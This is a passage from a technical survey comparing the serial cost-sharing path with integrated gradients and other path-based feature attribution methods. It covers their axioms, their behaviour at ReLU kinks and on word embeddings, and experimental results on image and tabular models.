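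This may be acceptable if the goal is to compare an applicant with a particular group. If the baseline is the group's average, each displacement measures how unusual the applicant is on that feature. The serial path then moves the ordinary features into place first and gives the most unusual feature whatever change remains. But standard deviations produce odd results for rare yes-or-no features. A feature that is true for 1% of people has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so switching it on counts as a displacement of 10. It would usually arrive last, even if it's minor.

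Percentile ranks are another option. They put all features on a scale from 0 to 100, but stretch some parts of each scale and compress others. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* points out that these nonlinear changes alter the serial path. Integrated gradients, like the Aumann-Shapley rule, is also sensitive to them. Dividing each displacement by itself would give the straight line again, as it does with demands.

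It is safest to use the serial path only where someone can justify the scale before seeing the scores. For instance, a lender might decide that a $10,000 shortfall is as serious as one missed payment. Anyone who publishes serial scores should also publish the scale. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that researchers should report the assumptions behind any attribution, including the baseline and the path.

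### Word embeddings

Language models represent each word or part of a word as an embedding, a list of often hundreds of numbers. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a list of zeros as the baseline and score each number with integrated gradients. We can then add up the scores of a word's numbers to get the word's score.

The individual numbers in an embedding usually have no meaning of their own. We could rotate the embeddings' coordinate system and adjust the model to undo the rotation, and every prediction would stay the same. Integrated gradients would also give each word the same total, because a straight line is the same line in any coordinates, but the serial path can give different totals.

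Suppose word A has the embedding $(3, 4)$ and word B has the embedding $(4, 0)$. The model multiplies A's component along the direction $(3, 4)$, which is $(3a_1 + 4a_2)/5$, by B's first coordinate, so the output is $5 \times 4 = 20$. In these coordinates, the serial scores are 9.1 for A and 10.9 for B. If we rotate A's coordinates so that its embedding becomes $(5, 0)$, the scores are 12 and 8. This reverses the ranking of the two words, although the model and the sentence are the same. Integrated gradients gives each word 10 in both cases.

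We can fix this by treating each word as a single participant. Let $d_w$ be the displacement of word $w$'s whole embedding and $\|d_w\|$ its length. The word then moves straight from its baseline $x_w'$ to its final embedding:

$$\gamma_w(t) = x_w' + \min(t, \|d_w\|)\,\frac{d_w}{\|d_w\|}.$$

This gives scores of 12 and 8 in either coordinate system. It still assumes that the length of an embedding measures how far a word is from its baseline. If we stretch one axis of the embeddings and adjust the model to compensate, the lengths change and the scores may change too. A model's designers have little reason to give these lengths a consistent meaning, so the case for the serial path is weaker for text than for pixels.

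### When the path runs along a kink

Many neural networks use the function $\text{ReLU}(z)$, which equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. It has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. A path can cross a kink without affecting the integral, because a single moment adds nothing to it. But if the path runs along a kink for some time, the partial derivatives don't exist there, and a program has to fill in values for them.

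This happens with $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(5, 1)$ with a baseline of zero. On the serial path, both features are equal until they reach 1, which is exactly where the minimum switches from one to the other. We can write this function in two ways:

$$x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \;=\; x_2 - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

Software commonly sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. During the first stage, the input to ReLU is always zero, so its term drops out of the gradient. The program on the left has a gradient of $(1, 0)$, so the first feature gets a score of 1, while the program on the right has a gradient of $(0, 1)$, so the second feature gets a score of 1. In the second stage, only the first feature moves, from 1 to 5, and the output doesn't change.

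| Method | $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | $x_2 - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The two programs compute the same function, but their serial scores are opposites. This violates implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that two networks with identical outputs get identical scores. Integrated gradients avoids the problem here because the first feature is larger than the second everywhere on the straight line after its starting point.

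Baseline Shapley needs only the outputs, so it can't depend on how we write the function. (The 2020 preprint by Sundararajan and Najmi gives scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for this example, which is an error. Moving either feature from its baseline to its final value changes the minimum by 0 or 1, so an average over the orders can't fall outside that range.)

The completeness check doesn't catch the problem, since both serial answers add up to 1. In general, while the input to a ReLU stays at zero, that input isn't changing, so the ReLU adds nothing to the sum of the scores, whatever slope we choose. The choice only moves credit from one feature to another.

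With this function and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients has the same problem only if both features have the same displacement. The serial path follows the kink for every input in which both features are positive, because it starts by increasing them equally.

Setting ReLU's slope at zero to one half makes the two programs agree, with scores of 0.5 each. Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that rounds off the corner, gives the same result in the limit as the rounding gets tighter. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that these scores converge to those of integrated gradients, provided no stretch of the straight line lies on a kink.

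When a stretch of the serial path lies on a kink, the limit can still depend on how we write the function. $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(z))$ equals $\text{ReLU}(z)$, but at $z = 0$ their smoothed versions have slopes of $1/3$ and $1/2$, respectively. If we use the nested form in the left-hand program, the scores tend to $2/3$ and $1/3$ instead of 0.5 each.

A better repair is to add a little random noise to the baseline and average the scores over several runs. If the first feature starts slightly ahead, the second gets a score of about 1, and the reverse happens if the second starts ahead. With noise that treats both features alike, the average is 0.5 each. This average depends on the function but not on how we write it. However, it requires more gradients, and in any single run a tiny change in the baseline can move all the credit from one feature to the other.

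In a fully connected network, each ReLU receives a weighted sum of features plus a constant called the bias. This sum stays at zero along the serial path only if the weights of the moving features cancel exactly and the bias cancels whatever remains. Training rarely produces such exact cancellation. It is much more likely when someone designs a model to compare features, for example by taking the smaller of two incomes.

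Convolutional networks can have this problem with ordinary trained weights. They apply the same filter at every position in an image, so a flat area produces the same value throughout its interior. Many of these networks then use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. If all the values in a window are tied, the position the program selects receives the gradient, and this determines which pixels get the credit.

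The serial path creates such ties because it passes through clipped images. With a black baseline, the whole image is a uniform grey until the darkest pixel reaches its final value. After that, any area whose pixels are all brighter than the current level is still flat. The straight line dims the original image, which leaves different pixels different, so it produces these ties only where the original is already flat, such as on a plain white background. Anyone using serial attribution on images should therefore test whether a little noise in the baseline changes the scores.

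### What carries over from cost sharing

Results about cost sharing don't automatically apply to neural networks. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that Friedman's theorem about path methods covers only smooth cost functions and shares that are never negative. Networks with ReLU aren't smooth, and their scores can be negative.

Demand monotonicity still holds for the serial path if the output never falls as the feature rises and the path doesn't run along a kink. Dangxing Chen's *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) studies this property for credit scoring, where one more overdue payment should never reduce the risk attributed to overdue payments. Chen shows that Baseline Shapley has the property and integrated gradients doesn't, and explains that under Baseline Shapley "the new path covers the old path." The new serial path also covers the old one when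 a feature rises.

Chen also argues that the property isn't always necessary. If we want to explain why an applicant's risk has risen since last month, we can use last month's record as the baseline. If only the number of overdue payments has changed, any path method attributes the whole increase to that feature.

The protection against larger demands also carries over, even if the output isn't monotonic. Suppose the second feature in the example $1 - e^{-(x_1+x_2)}$ is 30 instead of 3, perhaps because someone typed an extra zero. The first feature's score falls from 0.25 to 0.03 under integrated gradients, but its serial score stays at 0.43.

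This protection has a cost when we compare features by their scores per unit. One of Chen's examples is a model whose estimated risk of default is

$$\min(0.2x_1 + 0.1x_2,\; 0.3),$$

where $x_1$ counts payments more than two months overdue and $x_2$ counts payments between one and two months overdue. A longer delay is always at least as serious as a shorter one. For an applicant with three long delays and one short one, the serial path reaches the limit of 0.3 as soon as there is one of each. The long delays get 0.2 in total, or 0.067 each, while the single short delay gets 0.1. Someone who read these scores might conclude that a short delay is worse. Integrated gradients gives 0.086 for each long delay and 0.043 for the short one, which has the right order. Chen finds that integrated gradients preserves such comparisons in general, while Baseline Shapley can fail to.

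The strategic results mostly don't carry over. Pixels don't choose their brightness, so the idea of an equilibrium doesn't apply to them. People do control some features, such as how much they borrow. But a loan applicant cares about the lender's decision, which depends on the model's output and not on how we divide that output among the features. The applicant has no reason to change a feature just to improve that feature's score.

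Incentives matter if someone gets paid according to the scores. For example, a company might use a model to predict sales and reward each advertising team for the sales the model attributes to its spending. The teams would then be in much the same position as users of a shared facility, and could gain by raising their spending or by splitting it among several columns of the data.

For explanations that help people decide what to change, the baseline may matter more than the path. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest setting the baseline to the applicant's own values for features the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then don't differ from the baseline, so they get no credit or blame under any path. The remaining scores explain only the part of the decision the applicant could have influenced.

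## Do the axioms behind integrated gradients rule out the serial path?

The axioms in the paper that introduced integrated gradients don't rule out the serial path. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that linearity, dummy, completeness and implementation invariance leave only path methods, and that symmetry then leaves only the straight line. But serial attribution satisfies all these axioms, as long as its path doesn't run along a kink in the model. Later papers excluded it by adding stronger axioms, each of which conflicts with something the serial path was designed to do.

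### What symmetry requires

As in cost sharing, two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the function's output. If they also have the same baseline value and the same actual value, the axiom requires them to get the same score.

The 2017 proof considers only a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. Suppose a path lets feature 1 get ahead of feature 2 between the points $(a, a)$ and $(b, b)$. We can build a symmetric function that changes only on that stretch. Clip both features to the range from $a$ to $b$, subtract $a$ from each, and multiply the results. Feature 1's score is then the area under the path inside a small square, and feature 2's is the area above it. Feature 1 is ahead, so the path lies below the diagonal and feature 2 gets more. This violates symmetry, so neither feature can ever get ahead. (The function in the original proof has two conflicting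 values when one feature is below $a$ and the other above $b$. Lerma and Lucas replaced it with a product like this one.)

Lerma and Lucas point out that this proves less than the paper claimed. Features with the same baseline and the same final value must move together, but symmetry doesn't restrict how features move relative to each other if they start or end at different values. In an image with a black baseline, all pixels of brightness 60 must brighten together, and so must all pixels of brightness 200, but the two groups can brighten at different rates. In a table where every column has a different displacement, symmetry doesn't restrict the path at all.

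Their counterexample adds a bend to the straight line. The bend grows with the differences between the two features' baseline values and between their final values, and vanishes when both differences are zero. They call it "an artificial modification of a straight-line" and see no reason to use it without some justification. They say the bent path never doubles back, but this is true only when the differences are small. With a baseline of zero and an input of $(3, 1)$, for example, the second feature would fall to about −0.56 before rising to 1.

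Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example that avoids this problem. Features lie between 0 and 1, and a feature with displacement $d$ has covered a fraction $t^{d^2}$ of its distance at time $t$. If the displacements are 1 and 0.5, the first feature is halfway at $t = 0.5$ and the second has covered 84% of its distance. Features with equal displacements still move together, so symmetry holds.

### A counterexample with a purpose

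The serial path is also a counterexample. Two features with the same baseline and final value have the same displacement, so they stay equal along the whole path. A function that is symmetric in those features has equal slopes in them wherever they are equal, so they get equal scores. For $F = x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1, 1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, the serial scores are $1/3$, $1/3$ and $7/3$, while integrated gradients gives each feature 1.

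The serial path's purpose was to keep a small user's share from depending on larger users' demands, not to refute the symmetry claim. Lerma and Lucas found that their own example lacked this kind of justification.

The serial path's corners don't rule it out, even though the 2017 paper defines paths as smooth. If the path slows to a halt at each corner, it becomes a smooth function of time and every score stays the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, an earlier paper by Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, also notes that one of the 2017 paper's example paths has a corner.

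In an appendix, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn try a stronger symmetry axiom that also covers features with different values. It requires that swapping both the baseline values and the actual values of two symmetric features also swaps their scores. The serial path satisfies this axiom because swapping the values swaps the displacements, so the new path is the mirror image of the old one. For example, the serial scores for $(x_1+x_2)^3$ are 212 and 4 at $(5, 1)$, and 4 and 212 at $(1, 5)$.

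Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that this axiom isn't enough either. Their counterexample follows the straight line for every pair of baseline and input except one pair and its mirror image, where it turns a corner. The serial path is also a counterexample, and it uses one rule for all inputs.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still repeats the uniqueness claim, then argues that its own curved path preserves symmetry for the networks it studies. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also uses a path that isn't straight and proves a related property for geometric transformations that leave the model's output unchanged.

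### The repaired theorems

The argument that the basic axioms leave only path methods also needed correction, because it relied on Friedman's theorem, which doesn't cover negative scores. When scores can be negative, the basic axioms also allow paths that double back. For example, let $F = x_1x_2$, and let the first feature go from 0 to 1 while the second starts and ends at 0. The output is zero at both ends. A path through $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ gives scores of 1 and −1, although the second feature equals its baseline.

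*A Rigorous Study* excludes such methods with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards their actual values. For smooth models, the only methods that satisfy this axiom along with linearity, dummy and completeness are averages over paths on which no feature moves back towards its baseline value. The serial path is one of these paths.

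In the version of their paper published in 2025, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that several sets of axioms leave only integrated gradients.

| Axioms | What the serial path violates |
|---|---|
| A single path that never doubles back, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Affine scale invariance |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Affine scale invariance and proportionality |
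| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity |
| Credit in proportion to exponents, continuity | Credit in proportion to exponents |

The last two results are for smooth models. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the symmetric monotonicity result to networks with kinks, either by adding non-decreasing positivity or by adapting the monotonicity axiom.

They don't think these theorems settle which method to use. They doubt there is a single best method, and expect other axioms to favour other methods in some contexts. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The theorems therefore count against the serial path only to the extent that there is good reason to require the axioms it violates.

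### Affine scale invariance

Affine scale invariance requires scores to stay the same when we shift a feature's zero point, reverse its direction or change the size of its unit. The serial path meets the first two requirements because shifting or reversing a feature doesn't change the size of its displacement, but it fails the third because changing the unit does.

If every feature differs from its baseline, affine scale invariance lets us change the zero points and units so that the baseline is all zeros and the input all ones. Symmetry then forces the path to be straight. Changing back to the original units stretches the path but doesn't bend it, so the path is straight for every input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn observe that affine scale invariance gives the path the same shape for every input and baseline. The serial path violates this because features with small displacements finish early,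 so its shape depends on the displacements.

The axiom is easy to defend when features have unrelated units, since the choice of unit is then arbitrary. It is also useful in practice because developers often rescale each column before training a model, and the scores are the same for the raw and rescaled data. The case for it is stronger inside a network, where hidden-layer values have no natural unit. A forum post titled *Interpretability* uses integrated gradients to measure how one layer influences another, and defends the method by its consistency under changes of coordinates.

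Affine scale invariance is harder to defend when features share a unit. Suppose a model computes the area of a rectangle 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, with a baseline of zero. The serial scores are 2.5 for length and 0.5 for width, because only the length grew beyond 1 metre. If we measure both sides in feet, the proportions stay the same. But the axiom also requires the scores to stay the same if we measure the length in units of 3 metres and the width in metres. Both displacements are then 1, so each side must get 1.5. For features in the same unit, it would be enough to require that the scores stay the same when we rescale all the features together, and the serial path meets that requirement.

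### Proportionality

Proportionality, which is the same as average cost pricing, requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. The serial scores of 212 and 4 for $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ violate this.

If a model applies a curve to a weighted sum, as logistic regression does, proportionality and affine scale invariance together require each feature's score to be proportional to its weight times its displacement. This matches how people usually read such models, and it gives the same proportions whether we explain the predicted probability or the weighted sum. The serial path gives different proportions for the two. In the earlier example of a logistic function at $(1, 5)$, the first feature accounts for 17% of the change in the sum. Its serial share of the change in probability is 12% when the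 probability passes one half at a sum of 3, and 32% when it passes one half at a sum of 1.

Someone might want this difference, because if the probability has almost levelled off by the time the second feature makes most of its movement, that movement barely changed the probability, however much it added to the sum. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find proportionality fitting for investors whose joint return depends only on the total dollars invested. But they admit that it seems "more sensible in the cost-sharing context" than for models, and that whether it is appropriate depends on the application.

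### Equal slopes and equal scores

Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit, meaning a feature's score divided by its displacement. Suppose one function's slope in feature $i$ is no greater than another function's slope in feature $j$ at every point between the baseline and the input. Then $i$'s score per unit under the first function can't be greater than $j$'s under the second. The axiom also gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value.

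If the two slopes are equal everywhere, the condition holds in both directions, so the scores per unit must be equal too. With the baseline at zero, this determines how to divide a product. The slope of $x_1x_2$ in feature 1 is $x_2$, and so is the slope of $x_2^2/2$ in feature 2. By dummy and completeness, feature 2 gets all of $x_2^2/2$, which is $x_2/2$ per unit. So feature 1 must get $x_2/2$ per unit of $x_1$ in the product, or $x_1x_2/2$ in total. At $(3, 1)$, each feature gets 1.5. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repeat this step to divide every product of powers, then approximate other smooth functions by polynomials.

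The serial path gives 2.5 to feature 1, or 0.83 per unit, where the axiom allows only 0.5. We can see why by writing out both methods' scores per unit, with $d_i$ for the displacement of feature $i$ and $\gamma$ for the serial path:

$$\frac{IG_i}{d_i} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x' + td)\,dt, \qquad \frac{S_i}{d_i} = \frac{1}{|d_i|}\int_0^{|d_i|} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,dt.$$

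Integrated gradients averages every feature's slope over the whole path, while the serial path averages each feature's slope only until that feature stops. In the example, the slope is $x_2$ in both cases. Its average is 0.83 while feature 1 is moving but only 0.5 while feature 2 is moving, because feature 2 stops at 1. Equal slopes therefore guarantee equal serial scores per unit only when the displacements are the same size.

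The serial path satisfies the ordinary version of monotonicity, which compares the same feature's scores under two functions. If a model becomes more sensitive to a feature everywhere, that feature's score per unit can't fall.

The best reason to require symmetric monotonicity is that people compare features. In the credit model from the previous section, a long payment delay is always at least as serious as a short one, but the serial path attributes more to a short delay than to each long one. The axiom rules this out. The drawback is that a feature's first unit and its fifth can't count differently when we compare it with a feature that moved only one unit. If someone thinks that what happened after one feature stopped should be attributed to the feature that went further, they have to reject the axiom.

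### Credit in proportion to exponents

The last set of axioms starts from products of powers of the displacements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example is $x_1^{100}x_2$, with both features 2 units above a baseline of zero. Baseline Shapley gives each feature half of the output. Integrated gradients gives the first feature $100/101$ of it, because that feature accounts for 100 of the 101 factors in the product. Integrated gradients is the only method that divides all such products in proportion to their exponents and satisfies a continuity condition that extends this rule to other smooth functions.

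The serial path also gives the first feature $100/101$ of the output when both displacements are 2, but its division depends on the displacements. At $(1, 2)$ the output is 2. Integrated gradients gives 1.98 to the first feature and 0.02 to the second, while the serial scores are 0.99 and 1.01. Along the serial path, the output is 1 when both features reach 1, then doubles as the second feature continues to 2. The exponents describe only how strongly the output responds to each feature, so they don't reflect how far each one moved.

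### Reducing attribution to cost sharing

Sundararajan and Najmi tried to transfer the theorems of cost sharing to attribution all at once. They claim that if a method satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, its scores for any model with bounded slopes equal the cost shares in one cost-sharing problem minus those in another. They use this to transfer Friedman and Moulin's results for the Shapley-Shubik and Aumann-Shapley rules, but not the result for the serial rule.

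Their proof has two steps:

1. Shift each feature so that its baseline is zero, and reverse its direction if it lies below the baseline. All displacements are now zero or positive, like demands. (The paper decides whether to reverse a feature by the sign of its value, but it should use the sign of its displacement.)
2. If the output sometimes falls as a feature rises, add a linear function steep enough to make it rise everywhere. Divide the new function and the linear function separately, then subtract.

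For example, if $F = x_1x_2$ has a baseline of $(0, 2)$ and an input of $(3, 1)$, we can set $u_1 = x_1$ and $u_2 = 2 - x_2$. The baseline becomes $(0, 0)$ and the input is still $(3, 1)$. The function becomes $2u_1 - u_1u_2$, which falls as $u_2$ rises, at a rate of up to 3. Adding $3u_1 + 3u_2$ makes it nondecreasing in both variables between the baseline and the input.

| Function | Serial share of $u_1$ | Serial share of $u_2$ |
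|---|---|---|
| $5u_1 + 3u_2 - u_1u_2$ | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| $3u_1 + 3u_2$ | 9 | 3 |
| Difference | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The differences are the serial scores that we found for this example in the previous section.

The theorem assumes affine scale invariance, which would exclude serial attribution. But the proof only shifts and reverses features, without changing the size of a unit, and neither operation affects serial scores. We can therefore replace affine scale invariance with a weaker axiom that covers only shifts and reversals.

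### What a theorem for the serial path would need

Friedman and Moulin show that the serial rule is the only cost-sharing rule that satisfies additivity, dummy, demand monotonicity and an upper bound on shares. We might characterize serial attribution in a similar way, by requiring scores to satisfy these four axioms as well as completeness and invariance to shifts and reversals.

The upper bound would apply when the baseline is zero and the output is a function of the features' sum that never falls. No feature's score could then exceed the change in output if every feature moved as far as that one. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, the limit for the second feature is $2^3 = 8$. Its serial score is 4, but its scores under integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley are far above the limit. The bound is a questionable axiom if we want the scores to show the effect of removing a feature.

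*A Rigorous Study* shows why the reduction doesn't yet prove such a theorem. Friedman and Moulin consider only rules whose shares are never negative, and linearity and affine scale invariance don't guarantee this. The paper's counterexample is a method that gives a single feature the score $F(x') - F(x)$, the change in output with the wrong sign. This method satisfies both axioms, but when $F(x) = x$ and the input rises from 0 to 1, the score is −1, which can't be a cost share.

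Completeness excludes that method, but not all methods of this kind. The same paper describes a path that goes once around the unit square before following the diagonal, stretched to fit each baseline and input. The resulting method satisfies linearity, dummy, completeness and affine scale invariance. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1, 1)$, it gives $x_1$ a score of $-2/3$ and $x_2$ a score of $5/3$, even though the output never falls as either feature rises.

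Non-decreasing positivity fixes the reduction because both parts of the function then get shares that are zero or positive. For the serial path, demand monotonicity can also guarantee this if we require that a feature at its baseline value gets a score of zero. When the function is non-decreasing, raising the feature from its baseline can't lower its score, so the score can't become negative. The looping path violates demand monotonicity, since doubling $x_1$ in the example lowers its score from $-2/3$ to $-4/3$.

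With that condition added, the argument seems to work for smooth models, but it is only a sketch. For instance, Friedman and Moulin's theorem allows demands of any size, while a pixel's brightness has a maximum. A full proof would have to show that the result holds when features have limited ranges.

Kinks are a more serious obstacle. *A Rigorous Study* extends its path theorem to networks with ReLU only when the path does not run along a kink. The serial path does run along one in models such as $\min(x_1, x_2)$, so the axioms would need a separate rule there, such as averaging over slightly different baselines.

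## What do experiments show about replacing the straight line?

No published experiment appears to have tested the serial path on a trained model, so the closest evidence comes from tests of other alternatives to the straight line.

*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* draws the serial path, but its experiments compare only the straight line with the average over orders. They use two features and two classes, with 300 training points around (0, 0) and 300 around (1, 1). For a classifier made of decision trees and trained on these points, both methods gave the two features nearly equal scores. The researchers then scattered extra training points over the surrounding area and retrained the classifier. With 200 extra points, the average over orders gave the first feature up to six times the score of the second, while the straight-line scores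 changed much less.

The study favours the straight line when nothing else suggests a path, because it usually stays closer to the training data. But judging by the formula that generated the classes, the average over orders seems to describe this example better. Starting from (0, 0), raising only the first feature to 1 takes the probability of the second class from 0 to 1, while raising only the second feature leaves it at 0. The average over orders therefore gives the first feature all the credit for the move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The straight line gives each feature about half, because it crosses the boundary between the classes where the two slopes are almost equal. This split does not reflect the real difference between the features that the classifier learned from the extra data. The serial path would give the same split, since the displacements are equal and the two paths coincide.

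### Moving the least sensitive features first

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) uses the model's gradients to choose the path. At each step, the method finds the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest partial derivatives in absolute size and moves only those towards their final values. The aim is to avoid steep regions where irrelevant pixels pick up large scores. As on the serial path, no pixel moves backwards and some finish before others. Unlike the serial order, which depends only on the input, the baseline and the scale, the guided order depends on the model's gradients.

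As a result, the guided method is not linear. Kapishnikov and colleagues left additivity for further study, but a small example shows that it fails. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 1).

| Function | Feature that moves first | Guided scores | Serial scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2 + x_1$ | 2 | 2, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| $2x_2$ | 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Sum of the two functions | 1 | 1, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |

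The guided scores for the separate functions add up to 2 and 2, but the method gives 1 and 3 for the sum of the functions. Adding $2x_2$ changes which feature moves first and halves the first feature's score, even though the term doesn't involve that feature. This is consistent with Friedman's theorem, which, as described in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, allows only averages over paths that don't depend on the function.

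Kapishnikov and colleagues tested how well the scores picked out objects that people had marked in images. On their measure, random scores would get 0.5 and perfect scores would get 1. All the methods that needed a baseline used a black image. In some runs, the guided path also had to pass through 20 points on the straight line, called "anchors".

| Model and images | Straight line | Guided | Guided, 20 anchors | Edge detector |
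|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 0.629 | 0.705 | 0.691 | 0.611 |
| Inception, ImageNet | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.611 |
| ResNet, Open Images | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 | 0.606 |
| Inception, retina scans | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 | 0.643 |

The guided path did better on everyday photographs, but without anchors it did much worse on retina scans. The last column gives a reason to be cautious about the measure, because an edge detector scored better than integrated gradients on Open Images even though it uses only differences between neighbouring pixels and does not use the model.

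Another of their tests needs no marked objects. It follows a loop from an image through two random points and back, and assumes each pixel's scores over the loop should add up to zero. The guided path's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than the straight line's. However, this test favours any method that produces small scores, whether or not it divides credit well.

### Newer paths

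Most recent studies use deletion and insertion scores. Deletion replaces pixels with a neutral value, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. Insertion starts from a neutral image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses singular value decomposition to break the difference between the image and the baseline into patterns. Its path adds the largest patterns first and fine detail last. On ImageNet, with a black baseline and 200 steps, the insertion-minus-deletion score improved for all three models.

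| Model | Straight line | Guided | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.251 | 0.342 |
| VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.281 | 0.374 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.303 | 0.378 |

The improvement was smaller for VGG16 on photographs of flowers, where the score rose only from 0.318 to 0.322. In a pilot study on text, the spectral path performed almost as well as the straight line only when its settings made it nearly straight.

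Like the serial path, the spectral path doesn't depend on the model, so its scores are additive. But one pattern can brighten a pixel and a later one can darken it again, so a pixel that equals its baseline value can receive a score. This can't happen on the serial path.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* replaces the straight line with a path chosen to avoid steep regions of the model. Its simplest test uses a small network that separates two interlocking crescents of points and whose output is almost flat away from the boundary. The straight line gives some points deep inside the same crescent very different scores, while the new path gives them similar ones. The paper also reports better results for photographs in tests that mask the highest-ranked pixels.

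Its theoretical argument is less convincing. It proposes an axiom against cancellation, under which the absolute scores must add up to the absolute change in output, and claims that its path satisfies this. But no path method can satisfy the axiom for $F = x_1 - x_2$ when both features rise from 0 to 1. Every path gives scores of 1 and −1, so the absolute scores add up to 2, although the output doesn't change.

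*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) replaces the path through inputs with a path through probability distributions. Its method, Reveal-IG, starts with random noise, gradually concentrates the distribution around the image, and then divides the change in the model's average output. For ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with pixels ranked by absolute score, insertion minus deletion was 0.196 for Reveal-IG and 0.080 for integrated gradients. With only positive scores, it was 0.234 for Reveal-IG and 0.076 for integrated gradients.

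They also trained small networks on three tabular datasets. One measure tests whether the prediction rises when features with positive scores are revealed first. Another is the largest change in the scores after small changes to the input.

| Data | Direction, straight line | Direction, Reveal-IG | Instability, straight line | Instability, Reveal-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.82 | 0.97 | 6.44 | 2.47 |
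| California housing | 2.23 | 2.18 | 13.89 | 6.79 |
| Wine quality | 1.37 | 1.44 | 5.49 | 2.19 |

The scores became much more stable, but the results for direction were mixed. We can't attribute the differences to the path alone, because Reveal-IG also changes the starting point and averages over many inputs at each step. Reveal-IG takes about seven times as long as integrated gradients on ResNet-50.

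Murphy and Shrestha use a two-feature example to show one weakness of the straight line. They moved a bump in the output around a circle, always far from the input they were explaining. The integrated-gradients scores changed sharply when the bump crossed the straight line. A bump on the serial path would similarly affect that path's scores.

For language models, integrating along any path may cause problems. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares a gradient-based method with a version that integrates along the straight line from an all-zero input. Integration made the explanations worse and concentrated the scores on the earliest parts of the text. The paper attributes this to the part of the path that passes through inputs unlike the training data. A serial path from the same baseline would also pass through such inputs.

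### Separating the path from the baseline

Many new methods change the baseline and the path together. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, separate the two. They took the curved paths that image generators produce between noise and a photograph and straightened them without moving either end. They tested two image classifiers on three collections of photographs with up to nine measures, which gave 48 comparisons per generator.

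Curving the path brought no consistent benefit. For paths from a diffusion model, the straight version did significantly better in 33 comparisons and worse in 3. For a second generator, whose paths were already straighter, the straight version did better in 10 and worse in 13.

Another of their experiments, closer to the serial path, uses random paths on which each feature moves only towards its final value, but at its own irregular pace. Kavak and Wachinger call such paths "coordinate-monotone", and the serial path is one of them. The table gives averages over both classifiers and all three collections. Correlation measures how well the total score of a random group of features predicts the drop in output from replacing that group.

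| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 |
| Guided path, black baseline | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.062 |
| Straight line, 1 noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 |
| 9 random paths, 1 noise baseline | 0.114 | 0.398 | 0.052 |
| 16 random paths, 1 noise baseline | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 |
| 16 straight lines, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 |

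Keeping the straight line but replacing its black baseline with noise improved results far more than guiding the path did, though the path still made some difference. Nine random paths with 11 steps each, which need about as many gradients as one straight line with 100 steps, did better than that line on deletion and insertion but worse on correlation. With 16 runs of 100 steps each, varying the baseline did better than varying the path in 40 of 48 comparisons and worse in one.

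These results give limited support for trying the serial path. They show that paths of its general type can improve some scores, but the improvement may come from averaging over several paths, and the serial rule uses only one.

### What these scores can show

Deletion and insertion tests measure whether altering highly ranked features changes the output. They use only the order of the scores, so they can't show whether a division of credit is right. In the earlier cube example, $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), integrated gradients (180 and 36) and the serial path (212 and 4) both rank the first feature first, so they get the same deletion and insertion scores.

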